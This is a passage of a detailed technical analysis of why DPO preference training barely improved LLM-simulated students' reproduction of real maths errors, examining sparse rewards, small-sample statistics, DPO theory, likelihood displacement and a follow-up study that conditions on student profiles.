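A more direct test of the explanation is to reward only Errors and see whether the Errors score changes. Scarlatos and colleagues trained a separate version of the 3B model for each of six of the seven metrics, using pairs ranked by that metric alone, and tested each version on a random fifth of the test data. The decimals in the Errors scores are again consistent with a sample of 178 turns.

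| Reward | Score on the rewarded metric, before and after | Errors | Matches out of 178 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 0.0506 | 9 |
| Average of all seven | – | 0.0562 | 10 |
| Acts | 0.6795 → 0.6949 | 0.0506 | 9 |
| Correctness | 0.5546 → 0.5852 | 0.0506 | 9 |
| Errors | 0.0506 → 0.0562 | 0.0562 | 10 |
| Knowledge | 0.8723 → 0.8756 | 0.0730 | 13 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.7417 → 0.7453 | 0.0730 | 13 |
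| Tutor response | 0.2102 → 0.2113 | 0.0618 | 11 |

Rewarding Errors alone added one match, while rewarding Knowledge or cosine similarity added four. Scarlatos and colleagues conclude that most rewards led to high performance on the corresponding metric, and that Errors was the exception because its reward was "likely too sparse". This wording is firmer than the "possibly" they used for the main result.

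The pattern fits their explanation. Knowledge and cosine similarity are graded, and a reply that repeats the student's error will often score well on both. A model trained on a graded reward might therefore learn some of what it could not learn from the all-or-nothing reward. Scarlatos and colleagues similarly suggest that correlations between the metrics may explain why training on one affects another.

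But the counts are too small to support this. In the most favourable case for the Knowledge reward, the model would have kept all nine of the SFT model's matches and added four, so only four of the 178 turns would have changed, all in the same direction. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight. Even if it lost none, a model would have to gain at least six matches for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and no reward in the table came close to that.

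Choosing which result to highlight adds to the problem. Seven trained versions and seven metrics give 49 comparisons with the SFT model, and some will look interesting by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026) argues in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* that ablations like this one, which compare many models on the same questions, need to account for both the pairing of questions and the number of comparisons.

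The study's own results also give a clear sign that the sample was too small. The row for the average reward repeats the main 3B comparison on a fifth of the data, and there DPO raised the number of matches from 9 to 10. On the full test set, the number fell from 74 to 53. If these are the same two models, matches on the other 730 turns must have fallen from 65 to 43. The SFT model happened to score low on the small sample, at 5.1 per cent against 8.2 per cent overall, which makes every other row look better by comparison.

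The Errors-only run is therefore consistent with a reward too sparse to learn from, but also with a modest improvement or decline. It would help to know how many pairs that run used, but Scarlatos and colleagues do not report this.

### What human judges found

To check the automatic scores, Scarlatos and colleagues recruited people with experience of teaching or tutoring maths. They rejected one person's work as poor and used the ratings of the other three. The three rated 190 student turns from 38 dialogues, with 20 turns rated by two people.

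| Method | Acts | Correctness | Errors | Linguistic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.7905 | 0.6377 | 0.0612 | 0.5405 |
| Zero-shot | 0.6143 | 0.6087 | 0.0408 | 0.3155 |
| Oracle | 0.6476 | 0.7101 | 0.2449 | 0.4071 |

The Errors scores are consistent with 49 judgments, of which DPO matched 3, zero-shot prompting matched 2 and the oracle matched 12. Some turns may count twice, because the Acts scores are consistent with 210 judgments, which equals the 190 turns plus the 20 repeats.

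With so few matches, the usual error bars are unreliable. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that intervals based on the formula above are often too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred items, and can extend below zero. For DPO's 3 out of 49, the standard 95 per cent interval starts at −0.6 per cent. The Wilson interval, one of the paper's recommended alternatives, gives 2 to 17 per cent for DPO, 1 to 14 per cent for zero-shot prompting and 15 to 38 per cent for the oracle. The oracle's advantage is probably real, but DPO and zero-shot prompting are indistinguishable on this criterion.

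The evaluators did not rate the SFT model, so their scores cannot confirm that DPO made Errors worse, but they do help to assess the automatic judge. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. On Errors, it was 0.61 between the evaluators and the judge, and 0.62 between one evaluator and another. The judge therefore agreed with the evaluators about as well as they agreed with each other, although few of the 20 shared turns can have involved a student error.

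With a kappa of 0.61, the judge may still make mistakes, and these matter more when successes are rare. If it wrongly accepted one in fifty non-matching replies, it would add about 17 false matches to each model's total, which is similar to the differences between SFT and DPO. These false matches would add noise to both totals without necessarily favouring either model. In training, they would also reward replies that do not contain the student's error.

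### Did DPO learn from the pairs?

Validation loss fell from 0.693 at the start to 0.6458 for the 3B model and 0.6426 for the 8B model, which suggests that DPO did change the models. If it had barely changed them, the results would provide little evidence about the reward.

The fall in validation loss looks small because $\beta$ is only 0.1. If every validation pair had the same loss of 0.6426, the modelled preference for the chosen reply would be $e^{-0.6426}=0.526$, and the implicit reward margin would be $\ln(0.526/0.474)=0.104$. Dividing by $\beta$ gives a change of 1.04 in the log ratio of the two replies. The chosen reply would then be about 2.8 times as probable, relative to the rejected one, as it was before training. For the 3B model, the figure is 2.6. The pairs certainly varied, but because the loss is a convex function of the margin, the average margin must be at least 0.104.

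So the models learned something from DPO about which replies score higher, and this carried over to pairs outside the training set. A lower loss does not guarantee better replies, as Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove for win rates in *Preference learning made easy*. But *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes a 2.8-billion-parameter model whose win rate rose along with the share of pairs it ranked correctly, as long as it stayed close to its reference model. The student models probably stayed close to theirs, and their small gains on most metrics are consistent with that result.

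The loss provides no such evidence about Errors, because it averages over pairs that mostly differ in other ways, such as wording or dialogue act. It could fall just as far if DPO learned nothing about the students' mistakes.

Scarlatos and colleagues generated the test replies with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, because random sampling gave much worse scores in early trials. But the candidates for the training pairs had to differ from one another, so the SFT model's Errors score of 0.0815 or 0.0661 is only a rough guide to the success rate $p$ of a sampled candidate.

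Greedy decoding can also hide progress. In the earlier single-pair example, the student's mistake became more probable, but the correct answer was still more probable than the mistake, so a greedy reply could easily still score 0 on Errors.

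## Why do rare successes leave the training with little signal?

A preference pair carries direct information about a student's error only when one reply repeats the error and the other does not. How often a turn supplies such a pair depends on the success rate $p$, which is the probability that one sampled candidate repeats the error, and on the number of candidates $n$. If the candidates are independent samples, all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$ and all of them succeed with probability $p^n$. Every other outcome gives a contrast, so

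$$P(\text{contrast})=1-(1-p)^n-p^n.$$

The 8B SFT model matched 6.6 per cent of the students' errors on the test set. Scarlatos and colleagues sampled four candidates per turn. At that match rate, all four fail 76.1 per cent of the time and almost never all succeed, so the chance of getting both a success and a failure is 23.9 per cent. For the 3B model, which matched 8.15 per cent, the chance is 28.8 per cent.

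Sampling more candidates raises the chance of a success, but slowly. For a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, $n$ must reach $\ln 0.1/\ln(1-p)$, which is 34 candidates for the 8B model and 28 for the 3B model. The judge has to score every candidate, so 34 candidates require more than eight times as much scoring as four.

### Why an average success rate misleads

These figures assume the same success rate on every turn, which is unlikely. A student's next mistake is sometimes easy to anticipate because the dialogue has already shown that they ignore minus signs, whereas a misread digit is almost impossible to predict. The table shows four distributions of success rates that average 6.6 per cent, and the share of turns that would offer a contrast under each.

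| Success rates across turns | 4 candidates | 34 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% on every turn | 24% | 90% |
| 20% on a third of turns, 0 on the rest | 19% | 33% |
| 50% on 13.2% of turns, 0 on the rest | 12% | 13% |
| 100% on 6.6% of turns, 0 on the rest | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, sampling eight times as many candidates adds less than two percentage points, because four candidates already give a contrast on most of the turns where one is possible. In the last row, the model either always repeats the error or never does, so no number of candidates produces a contrast. The contrast formula is concave in $p$, so any variation between turns lowers the result. With four candidates and an average of 6.6 per cent, the result can therefore be at most 24 per cent.

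The published scores cannot show which row is closest to the truth, because each model wrote only one reply per test turn.

### How many of the 4,998 pairs could teach the error?

The number of informative pairs in the 8B model's training set can be estimated in three steps.

1. The test set probably had 908 turns on which the student was wrong, spread over 382 dialogues with about 11.7 student turns each. That is about 20 per cent of student turns. The preference pairs came from perhaps 1,500 to 2,100 student turns, so the student was wrong on roughly 300 to 425 of them.
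2. At a 23.9 per cent chance each, about 70 to 100 of those turns offered a contrast.
3. A turn with $k$ successes among $n$ candidates has $k(n-k)$ contrasting pairs, and the average over all outcomes is $n(n-1)p(1-p)$. For $n=4$ and $p=0.066$, this is 0.74 pairs per wrong turn, or about 220 to 310 pairs in all.

Nearly all pairs that contrast a matched error with an unmatched one should pass the minimum score gap of 0.1, because a match on Errors alone adds 0.143 to the score. These pairs would make up 4 to 6 per cent of the 4,998 pairs, or on average only three or four of the 64 pairs used in each update.

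The estimate assumes that the training and test dialogues have the same share of wrong turns, and that sampled candidates succeed as often as the greedy replies in the test. Sampled candidates may succeed less often, since Scarlatos and colleagues found that random sampling lowered performance. They may also succeed more often, because the SFT model had already trained for three epochs on the dialogues from which the pairs came and may have repeated some recorded errors from memory. The estimate also assumes equal success rates across turns. If the third row of the table were right, there would be only 120 to 170 contrasting pairs.

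In the run that rewarded only Errors, two failures had equal scores, so the gap filter removed pairs of failures and left only the contrasting pairs. If that run used the same fifth of the dialogues, the same arithmetic gives the 3B model about 270 to 380 pairs, enough for four to six updates. With the average reward, it had about 73 pairs.

The results look like those of a very short run. The Errors-only model had the same Acts score as the SFT model, and no score except Errors moved by more than 0.0033, whereas rewarding Correctness alone lowered cosine similarity by 0.0142. Training on Errors probably hardly changed the model, so its one additional match is weak evidence of what the same reward could do with several thousand contrasting pairs.

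### What happens to a reply that no pair contains

Suppose that none of a turn's candidates repeats the student's error. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, give a theorem about this case. Their Theorem 4.1 concerns a high-reward reply $y_h$ that lies outside the distribution from which the pairs come. A step of gradient descent on the DPO loss then leaves its probability unchanged:

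$$\pi_{\theta_{t+1}}(y_h\mid x)=\pi_{\theta_t}(y_h\mid x).$$

A language model gives every possible reply some probability, so unlimited sampling from the SFT model would eventually produce all of them. The theorem matters because a real training set contains only a few samples per turn.

The proof assumes that training can independently change each reply's log ratio, $f(x,y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. Only the replies in the preference pairs appear in the loss, so its gradient with respect to any other reply's log ratio is zero. Real models differ from this simplified setting in two ways.

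Probabilities must sum to one, so training on a pair of replies also changes the probabilities of replies missing from the pairs, even in a simple table with one adjustable score per reply. Suppose that "8" has a probability of 5 per cent, "-8" has 20 per cent, and the student's actual answer, "2", has 3 per cent but is not in any pair. An update in favour of "8" multiplies its weight by 1.5 and divides the weight of "-8" by 1.5. The weights now sum to 0.958, and dividing by that total raises "2" from 3.0 to 3.13 per cent. Every other missing reply, including nonsense, becomes more probable by the same proportion, 4.3 per cent. If the chosen reply had been the more probable of the pair, a small update would have made all the missing replies slightly less probable.

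A neural network also shares its parameters between replies. For a small step of size $\eta$ on one pair, the change in the log probability of any reply $y$ is approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\approx\eta\,\beta\,w\;\big\langle g(y),\;g(y_c)-g(y_r)\big\rangle,$$

where $g(y)$ is the gradient of the log probability of reply $y$ with respect to the parameters, and $w$ is the weight from the DPO gradient, which starts at one half. The angle brackets measure how far two directions in parameter space agree. A missing reply therefore gains probability if the network produces it in much the same way as the chosen reply, and loses probability if it is closer to the rejected one. A pair that prefers "8" to "-8" might well help "2", which is another positive number. Such spillover also explains how training on one dialogue can affect replies in another.

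*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports the departure from the theorem in a tiny network with four prompts and ten possible replies. Four replies were used as chosen replies, another four only as rejected ones, and two never appeared in the pairs. Those two gained probability during DPO.

Theorem 4.1 therefore does not hold as stated in a network with shared parameters, but a weaker version does. The loss contains no term that directly raises the probability of a missing reply. The probability of the student's error can still change, but only as a side effect of comparisons between other replies.

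Pan and colleagues show that the probability of a reply that appears in the pairs rises when the reply wins its comparisons more often than the current policy predicts. At the start of DPO, the policy predicts an even chance for every pair, so a reply's probability initially rises if it wins more than half of its comparisons. In the worked turn with the candidates "8", "i think -8", "-8" and "idk", both "8" and "i think -8" won all their comparisons. The first update therefore supports "i think -8", the correct answer in a student's wording, as strongly as the wrong answer "8".

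*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) arrives at a similar quantity by splitting the DPO loss into two parts. One part raises or lowers each reply's probability according to a score, which is the reply's average chance of winning minus one half. The other part ignores the preference labels and keeps the implicit rewards of different replies close together.

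When a criterion is all-or-nothing and a tie counts as half a win, if $k$ of the $n$ candidates succeed, each success scores $(n-k)/2n$ and each failure scores $-k/2n$. With one success among four candidates, the success scores 0.375 and each failure scores −0.125. With no successes, every score is zero, and the criterion has no influence on the update. GRPO has a similar problem when all the replies to a context earn the same reward.

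### Where the training would end

A single step may be small, so it is also worth asking which policy DPO would reach if it could minimise its loss completely. In Theorem 4.3, Pan and colleagues derive that policy from two distributions, which can be written $q_c$ for the chosen replies and $q_r$ for the rejected ones:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{q_c(y\mid x)}{q_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

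The theorem assumes that the chosen and rejected replies in a pair are independent draws. A short calculation shows where the ratio comes from. Under independence, when replies $y$ and $y'$ meet, the share of meetings that $y$ wins is

$$\frac{q_c(y)\,q_r(y')}{q_c(y)\,q_r(y')+q_c(y')\,q_r(y)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{q_c(y)}{q_r(y)}-\log\frac{q_c(y')}{q_r(y')}\right).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with $\log(q_c/q_r)$ as the reward. The best policy reweights the reference model by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so substituting this reward for $r$ gives the theorem.

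A reply that makes up 6 per cent of the chosen replies and 3 per cent of the rejected ones has a ratio of 2. With $\beta=1$, its weight relative to the reference model doubles. With $\beta=0.1$, its weight grows by a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024. A reply equally common among the chosen and rejected replies has a ratio of 1, so its weight does not change for any $\beta$.

One objection to the sparse-reward explanation is that, with perfect optimisation, rare successes would be enough. The formula depends on the ratio of the two distributions and not on the number of pairs, so a reply that is rare but nearly always wins should end up with a huge weight.

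The objection applies only to turns where at least one candidate gave the student's answer. Otherwise, both $q_c$ and $q_r$ are zero in the sample and the ratio is undefined. By the estimate above, this happened on about three quarters of the wrong turns. Even on the remaining turns, the 8B model had only about 78 updates to approach the optimum, and nearly all the pairs in each update were about something else.

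The independence assumption also fails when a program ranks the candidates by score. On the worked turn, "8" was always chosen and "-8" always rejected, so the ratio is infinite for "8" and zero for "-8". The loss then has no finite minimum and keeps falling as the gap between the two replies grows. Theorem 4.3 therefore describes the direction of training better than it predicts where a short run ends.

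For the Errors criterion, that direction depends on whether successes are more common among the chosen replies than among the rejected ones. When both replies fail to match the student's error, the ratio contains no preference for matching it. Among otherwise similar replies, the optimum then keeps the reference model's proportion of matches.

The overall success rate can still change, because the other criteria alter the mix of replies. Suppose that 60 per cent of the SFT model's replies are short, confident answers, and that 4 per cent of these match the student's error, compared with 10.5 per cent of the other replies. The overall match rate is then 6.6 per cent. If DPO raises the share of short, confident answers to 80 per cent without changing the match rate within either group, the overall rate falls to 5.3 per cent. These figures are invented to reproduce the observed fall in the 8B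 model's Errors score, which could therefore occur even if no pair contained any information about the errors.

### What pairs of two failures teach

When the student was wrong and $p=0.066$, about 87 per cent of possible pairs consisted of two failures. If half of these pairs passed the gap filter, as roughly half of all pairs did, the 8B training set contained about 800 to 1,100 of them, or between three and four for every pair that contrasted a failure with a success.

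These pairs tie on Errors, so the other metrics determine the winner. As in the worked turn, the winner can be a correct answer or a different mistake. Pairs that favour a different mistake could teach the model to make mistakes more often, but most of those mistakes would be the wrong ones.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, studied what DPO does with pairs whose two responses are nearly equal in quality. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them against a reference. They used the best and the worst as a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tied pair, treating the slightly better one as chosen. They compared training on the clear pairs alone with training on both kinds, and ran a similar comparison on summaries.

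Adding the ties lowered performance at almost every distance from the reference model, and it also kept the policy closer to that model. The theory predicts the second effect. If $\gamma$ is the true probability that people would prefer the chosen reply, the ideal DPO policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_c\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

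For a true tie, $\gamma$ is one half and the last factor is 1, so the ideal policy keeps the reference model's ratio between the two replies. Unlike Theorem 4.3, this result does not require the chosen and rejected replies to be independent.

The ties also weakened what the model learned from the clear pairs. With $\beta=0.1$, the average implicit reward margin on new clear pairs was 8.2 after training on clear pairs alone, but 2.4 when the training data included ties.

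Leaving ties out also had a drawback, because the model trained only on clear pairs strongly favoured some new translations over others of equal quality. Its margins on tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 4.8 for the model whose training included ties.

The pairs of two failures in the student data differ from these ties because the gap filter had already removed candidates with nearly equal average rewards. The remaining pairs tied on Errors but showed clear preferences about wording, dialogue act or correctness. They probably did not add much random noise, but because of them most DPO updates trained properties other than Errors.

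Chen and colleagues also replaced the Bradley–Terry model with two models that allow a third outcome, a tie. In one, the Rao–Kupper model, the chosen reply wins with probability $\sigma(d-\alpha)$, where $d$ is the implicit reward margin and $\alpha$ is the smallest difference a judge would notice. They set $\alpha=\ln 3$, so two equal replies tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. For a pair labelled as a tie, the gradient pulls the margin towards zero.

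With this change, adding ties no longer lowered performance, and the policy stayed closer to the reference model. The same loss could stop a model from learning arbitrary preferences between two failures, but it would not give the model any information about the student's actual error.

### Where the lost probability goes

Training on a pair of failed replies can also make a successful reply less likely, through the displacement that Lambert describes. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is harmless if the probability moves to equally good replies, but they call it catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

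The first experiments used the simplest case, a single prompt with replies of one token each. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. When the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average across ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. So displacement does not require long replies or conflicting training examples.

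A language model has a vector for each token and gives higher probability to tokens whose vectors point in the same direction as its internal state. A DPO update moves that state along the difference between the vectors of the chosen and the rejected token. If the two tokens are similar, most of what their vectors have in common cancels out. For "No" and "Never", that includes much of their negative meaning, and the remaining direction may be closer to the vector for "Yes" than to the one for "No".

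For longer replies, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity that they call the CHES score. If $H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and the rejected reply, the score is

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_c,H_r\rangle-\lVert H_c\rVert^2.$$

They trained separately on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the score range. The chosen replies lost more probability as the score rose, but gained probability in the sets with the lowest scores. The number of textual differences between the two replies did not predict the effect.

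The safety experiment is the closest parallel to the simulated students. Its goal was to train two models to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model generated two replies per request. A refusal was preferred to an answer, and a separate reward model chose between replies of the same type. For more than 70 per cent of the requests, both replies were refusals, so the preference for refusals could not separate them.

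| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

The training was meant only to increase refusals, but it greatly reduced them. Choosing the winner of the tied pairs at random gave similar results, so the reward model's rankings did not cause the drop. Refusal rates also fell when the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs in which both replies complied, which corresponds to two failures. The rates no longer fell when the researchers kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores.

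The parallel is limited because the two models already refused most requests, so their refusal rate could fall a long way, while the simulated students started from a success rate of about 7 per cent. Displaced probability could also move towards the student's error, but only one of a question's many possible answers repeats that error, so most of the displaced probability would probably go to other answers.

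Yan and colleagues offer another explanation for displacement, based on how quickly each probability changes. If the chosen reply has probability $\pi_c$ and the rejected one $\pi_r$, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to $\pi_r$ is larger than the gradient with respect to $\pi_c$ by a factor of $\pi_c/\pi_r$. With probabilities of 0.30 and 0.01, the factor is 30. As the rejected reply becomes less likely, training does more to suppress it and less to raise the chosen reply, which may also become less likely if the two share many tokens.

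In their ten-reply network, the probability of the chosen replies rose at first and then declined. The effect was mild when the starting model already produced both replies in a pair fairly often, as is usual for samples from an SFT model. The student models also had only one short round of training, which probably ended before this decline. But the damage was severe in the safety experiment, where the pairs also came from the model being trained. Sampling from the SFT model therefore does little to prevent the damage when the two replies are very similar.

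Guo and colleagues point out that the DPO loss stays the same if the log probabilities of both replies fall by an equal amount. They trace this to the part of the loss that keeps implicit rewards close to each other, which ordinary DPO computes only over the replies in the pairs. If it covered every possible reply, the ratio of a reply's probability to its reference probability would stay the same across all tied and unsampled replies. This part can't be computed in full for a language model, so they group the unsampled replies and treat them as one.

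Displacement may have caused the lower Errors scores, but there is no direct evidence for it because the published results for the simulated students do not include the probabilities of the chosen replies before and after DPO.

### Why SFT does not need to sample a success

SFT can learn from a reply that the model would almost never write. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, explain the difference by rewriting SFT as a kind of reinforcement learning. If $y^\star$ is the recorded reply, the gradient of the SFT loss equals

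$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^\star]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[y=y^\star]$ acts as a reward of 1 for the exact recorded reply and 0 for any other. This reward is even sparser than Errors, which accepts any wording of the same mistake. But the formula also divides by the model's probability of the reply. If the model would write the recorded reply once in a thousand samples, its weight is 1,000, which cancels the effect of its rarity. The reply comes from the training data, so the model trains on it equally often during SFT however rarely it would generate it.

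DPO has no such correction when its pairs come from the SFT model. A reply that the model writes once in a thousand samples would appear among four candidates on about one turn in 250. The recorded turn affects each candidate's score but is not itself a candidate.

Wu and colleagues regard the division by probability as a flaw, because it produces very large updates for improbable replies and encourages the model to memorise them. They instead multiply the loss on each token by the model's own probability for that token. On five sets of maths problems, this raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 15.7 points, compared with 2.1 points for ordinary SFT. The aim in those problems was to give the right answer. For a simulated student, the same change could be harmful, because it would give less weight to improbable tokens, such as an unexpected mistake.

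DPO also had far less data than SFT. Assuming the test set's rate of about 2.4 wrong turns per dialogue, the 1,147 training dialogues contained roughly 2,700 recorded errors, and SFT went through them three times. DPO had perhaps 70 to 100 turns on which one candidate showed the error and another did not. But even after SFT on all those errors, the models matched only one error in every 12 to 15 on new dialogues, so the shortage of successes in the preference pairs is unlikely to be the only obstacle.

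## Is sparse reward the true cause, or does the model lack information?

The main alternative to the sparse-reward explanation comes from *Who Am I?*, a May 2026 study whose six authors include all four from the original work. It attributes DPO's small gains to the model probably having too little information about the student, because it saw only the current dialogue. Two students can have the same conversation up to some point and then make different mistakes. A model that sees only the conversation cannot predict which mistake comes next, however many successes its training pairs contain.

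There are other candidates too, and each predicts something different about how to improve the Errors score.

| Explanation | What should raise the score |
|---|---|
| Sparse reward | More training pairs that contain the student's error, with no change to the context |
| Missing information | The student's history in the context, with no change to how the pairs are made |
| Unpredictable students | Nothing, once the model reaches the ceiling |
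| A pull towards correct answers | Training that makes the model err as often as students do |
| An unreliable judge | Labels that people have checked |
| Greedy decoding | Looking at the probability of the error instead of the single most likely reply |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a model given information about a student's habits should reproduce the student's errors more often, so this information would also make the reward less sparse.

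### A simulator that reads the student's history

The new dataset has 1,775 dialogues and 66,705 answers to multiple-choice questions, from 670 students on an online maths platform. The researchers split it by student, so the test students never appeared in training, but the system could read their earlier records. It consists of a profile writer, which summarises a student's history, and a simulator, which reads the profile and the dialogue and writes the next student turn. Training has four stages:

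1. GPT-5.4 writes a profile from the student's last eight answers and last three dialogues. The profile covers the share of correct answers on each skill, how those skills are changing, recurring misconceptions, typical dialogue acts and writing style.
2. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learns by SFT to write the recorded turn, given the dialogue and the profile. This is the simulator.
3. DPO trains the simulator on pairs in which the recorded turn is the chosen reply. The rejected reply comes from the SFT simulator with a different student's profile.
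4. A second Llama model learns to imitate GPT-5.4's profiles. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an online method that compares several outputs for the same input, then trains it to write profiles that help the simulator.

For the third stage, the researchers choose a mismatched profile whose success rate on a relevant skill differs from the real student's by at least 0.4. If the real student got one fraction question in five right, a profile with three in five would qualify. The simulator writes four replies using the mismatched profile, and the researchers keep those that average below 0.5 on Acts, Correctness and Errors. During DPO the context contains the real student's profile, so the simulator learns to prefer what this student said to what a stronger or weaker student might have said.

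These pairs remove the shortage of successes. Whenever the real student was wrong, the chosen reply contains the student's actual error. No rejected reply contains it, because a reply with the same error scores on both Correctness and Errors and averages at least two thirds, which is too high for a rejected reply.

The threshold also prevents some wrong answers from being rejected. When the student offered a wrong answer, a reply with a different wrong answer scores on Acts and Correctness, so it also averages two thirds and is never rejected. The rejected replies on these turns are mostly correct answers or admissions of not knowing, so the simulator learns more about when to be wrong than about which mistake to make. On turns where the student gave a correct answer, Errors does not apply. If the average then covers only Acts and Correctness, a wrong answer scores exactly 0.5 and is not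 rejected either. Training on these pairs would therefore discourage correct answers when the student was wrong, but not wrong answers when the student was right, which could make the simulator err more often overall.

In the fourth stage, the profile writer produces four profiles for the same history. The reward for each is the average log probability that the simulator, with its weights fixed, assigns to the student's recorded turns. This reward is graded, so it can rank two profiles even if neither leads the simulator to repeat the student's error. In one example, the average was −2.056 with GPT-5.4's profile and −1.953 with the trained writer's, which makes the recorded turns about 11 per cent more probable. GPT-5.4's profile identified no recurring misconception, while the trained writer's described a difficulty with rules about square numbers. The higher probability does not prove that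 the student had that difficulty.

### Did the history or the new pairs raise the score?

| Method | Errors, 8B | Errors, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.102 | 0.108 |
| DPO on the model's own samples | 0.108 | 0.119 |
| SFT with the raw history | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Full system | 0.149 | 0.127 |

The 8B scores are averages over five train-test splits, with standard deviations of 0.015 to 0.021. The dataset has 2,087 incorrect student turns and each test set contains a tenth of the students, so a test set should have about 200 such turns. The full system's lead over SFT with history is probably real, since it is about 2.6 standard errors if the five test sets do not overlap, even without pairing the turns.

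History alone helped much less, adding 0.009 at 8B (about 0.7 standard errors), which is close to what DPO added without any history. At 3B it added slightly less than DPO, and even the full system beat DPO by only 0.008. If missing information had been the only obstacle, the history should have helped more. But a small model may struggle to pick out what matters in a long record, which is why *Who Am I?* uses profiles.

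An ablation on one split separates some of the parts. The last column is an estimate that assumes the test set has 209 incorrect turns.

| Version, 8B | Errors | Approximate matches |
|---|---|---|
| Raw history, SFT only | 0.112 | 23 |
| Profile, SFT only | 0.115 | 24 |
| Profile, with DPO on the simulator | 0.143 | 30 |
| Profile, with GRPO on the profile writer | 0.142 | 30 |
| Full system, with both | 0.150 | 31 |

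Replacing the raw history with a profile added about one match, and the new DPO pairs then added about six. At face value, this supports the sparse-reward explanation, because the simulator had the same kind of information with and without DPO. But GRPO on the profile writer also added about six, and it changed only the profile the simulator read. That supports the information explanation, unless the new profiles mention more misconceptions and so lead the simulator to make more mistakes of every kind.

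One split is too little to decide between the two explanations. A gain of six matches in 209 is about 0.9 unpaired standard errors. Even a paired test on turn-by-turn results would reach the usual 5 per cent level only if DPO had gained six matches and lost none. Other ablations on this split also suggest a lot of noise. Removing the misconception section from the profile lowered the Errors score to 0.096, but removing all three knowledge sections, including that one, lowered it only to 0.135. It is hard to see why removing more information would do so much less harm.

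The study also lacks the two versions that would best distinguish between the explanations. In the table below, the first row shows averages over five splits and the second row shows results from the single split.

| Context | SFT only | DPO on the model's own samples | DPO with the recorded turn as chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue only | 0.102 | 0.108 | No result |
| Dialogue and profile | 0.115 | No result | 0.143 |

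If missing information is the main obstacle, DPO on the model's own samples should work well once the model has a profile. If sparse reward is the main obstacle, using the recorded turn as the chosen reply should help even without a profile. A profile alone would do little to reduce sparsity. With four candidates per turn, raising the success rate from 0.102 to 0.115 increases the chance of a contrast from 35 to 39 per cent.

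### What the history and the dialogue contain

The small effect of history is weak evidence about the effect of information in general, because this history contained few details about errors. In *Who Am I?*, the record of a past answer shows whether the student was right, but not which wrong option they chose. Specific mistakes appear only in past dialogues. The last three included a dialogue on the relevant skill for 21.6 per cent of turns, and using every past dialogue would raise this to 22.6 per cent. The last eight answers covered the skill on 47.3 per cent of turns.

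A model can also learn about a student through its weights. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the pooled records of many students, then continued training a separate adapter (a small set of additional weights) on each student's records. In chess, these simulators predicted 51.5 per cent of a player's moves, compared with 45.4 per cent for Maia2, a chess model given only the player's rating, and 23.2 per cent for GPT-5.4 with the player's history in its prompt. On multiple-choice maths questions, the simulators chose the same option as the student 63.8 per cent of the time, only slightly more than GPT-5.4's 61.2 per cent. The chess players had about 1,000 training records each and the maths students about 153, which may partly explain the smaller lead over GPT-5.4 in maths. The maths score also counts correct answers, so it does not show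 how many mistakes the simulators reproduced.

Simulators may also fail to use information in the current dialogue. In *HACHIMI-II*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested a prompting method on the public dialogues that Scarlatos and colleagues had used. The method first predicts what the student understands and whether they will make a mistake, then writes a reply that fits the prediction. It reproduced 31.5 per cent of real errors, compared with 17.2 per cent for a prompt with a student profile and 9.9 per cent for the same method without the prediction step. An error counted as reproduced if it matched the real one in type of knowledge, stage of the solution and kind of cause, which is a looser test than mathematical equivalence. None of the three methods involved training, so a sparse reward cannot explain the differences.

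Most of the gain came from predicting when the student would be wrong. On turns where the student made an error, the profile prompt produced one at most 18 per cent of the time, and more than nine in ten of those errors counted as matches. The new method produced an error on 52 per cent of these turns, but only about 61 per cent of its errors matched. Its published balanced accuracy implies that it erred on only about 4 per cent of the other turns, so it was not simply making more mistakes everywhere. But on a second dataset the same calculation gives about 44 per cent, so much of the improvement there came from making mistakes too often.

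### How predictable is a student's next mistake?

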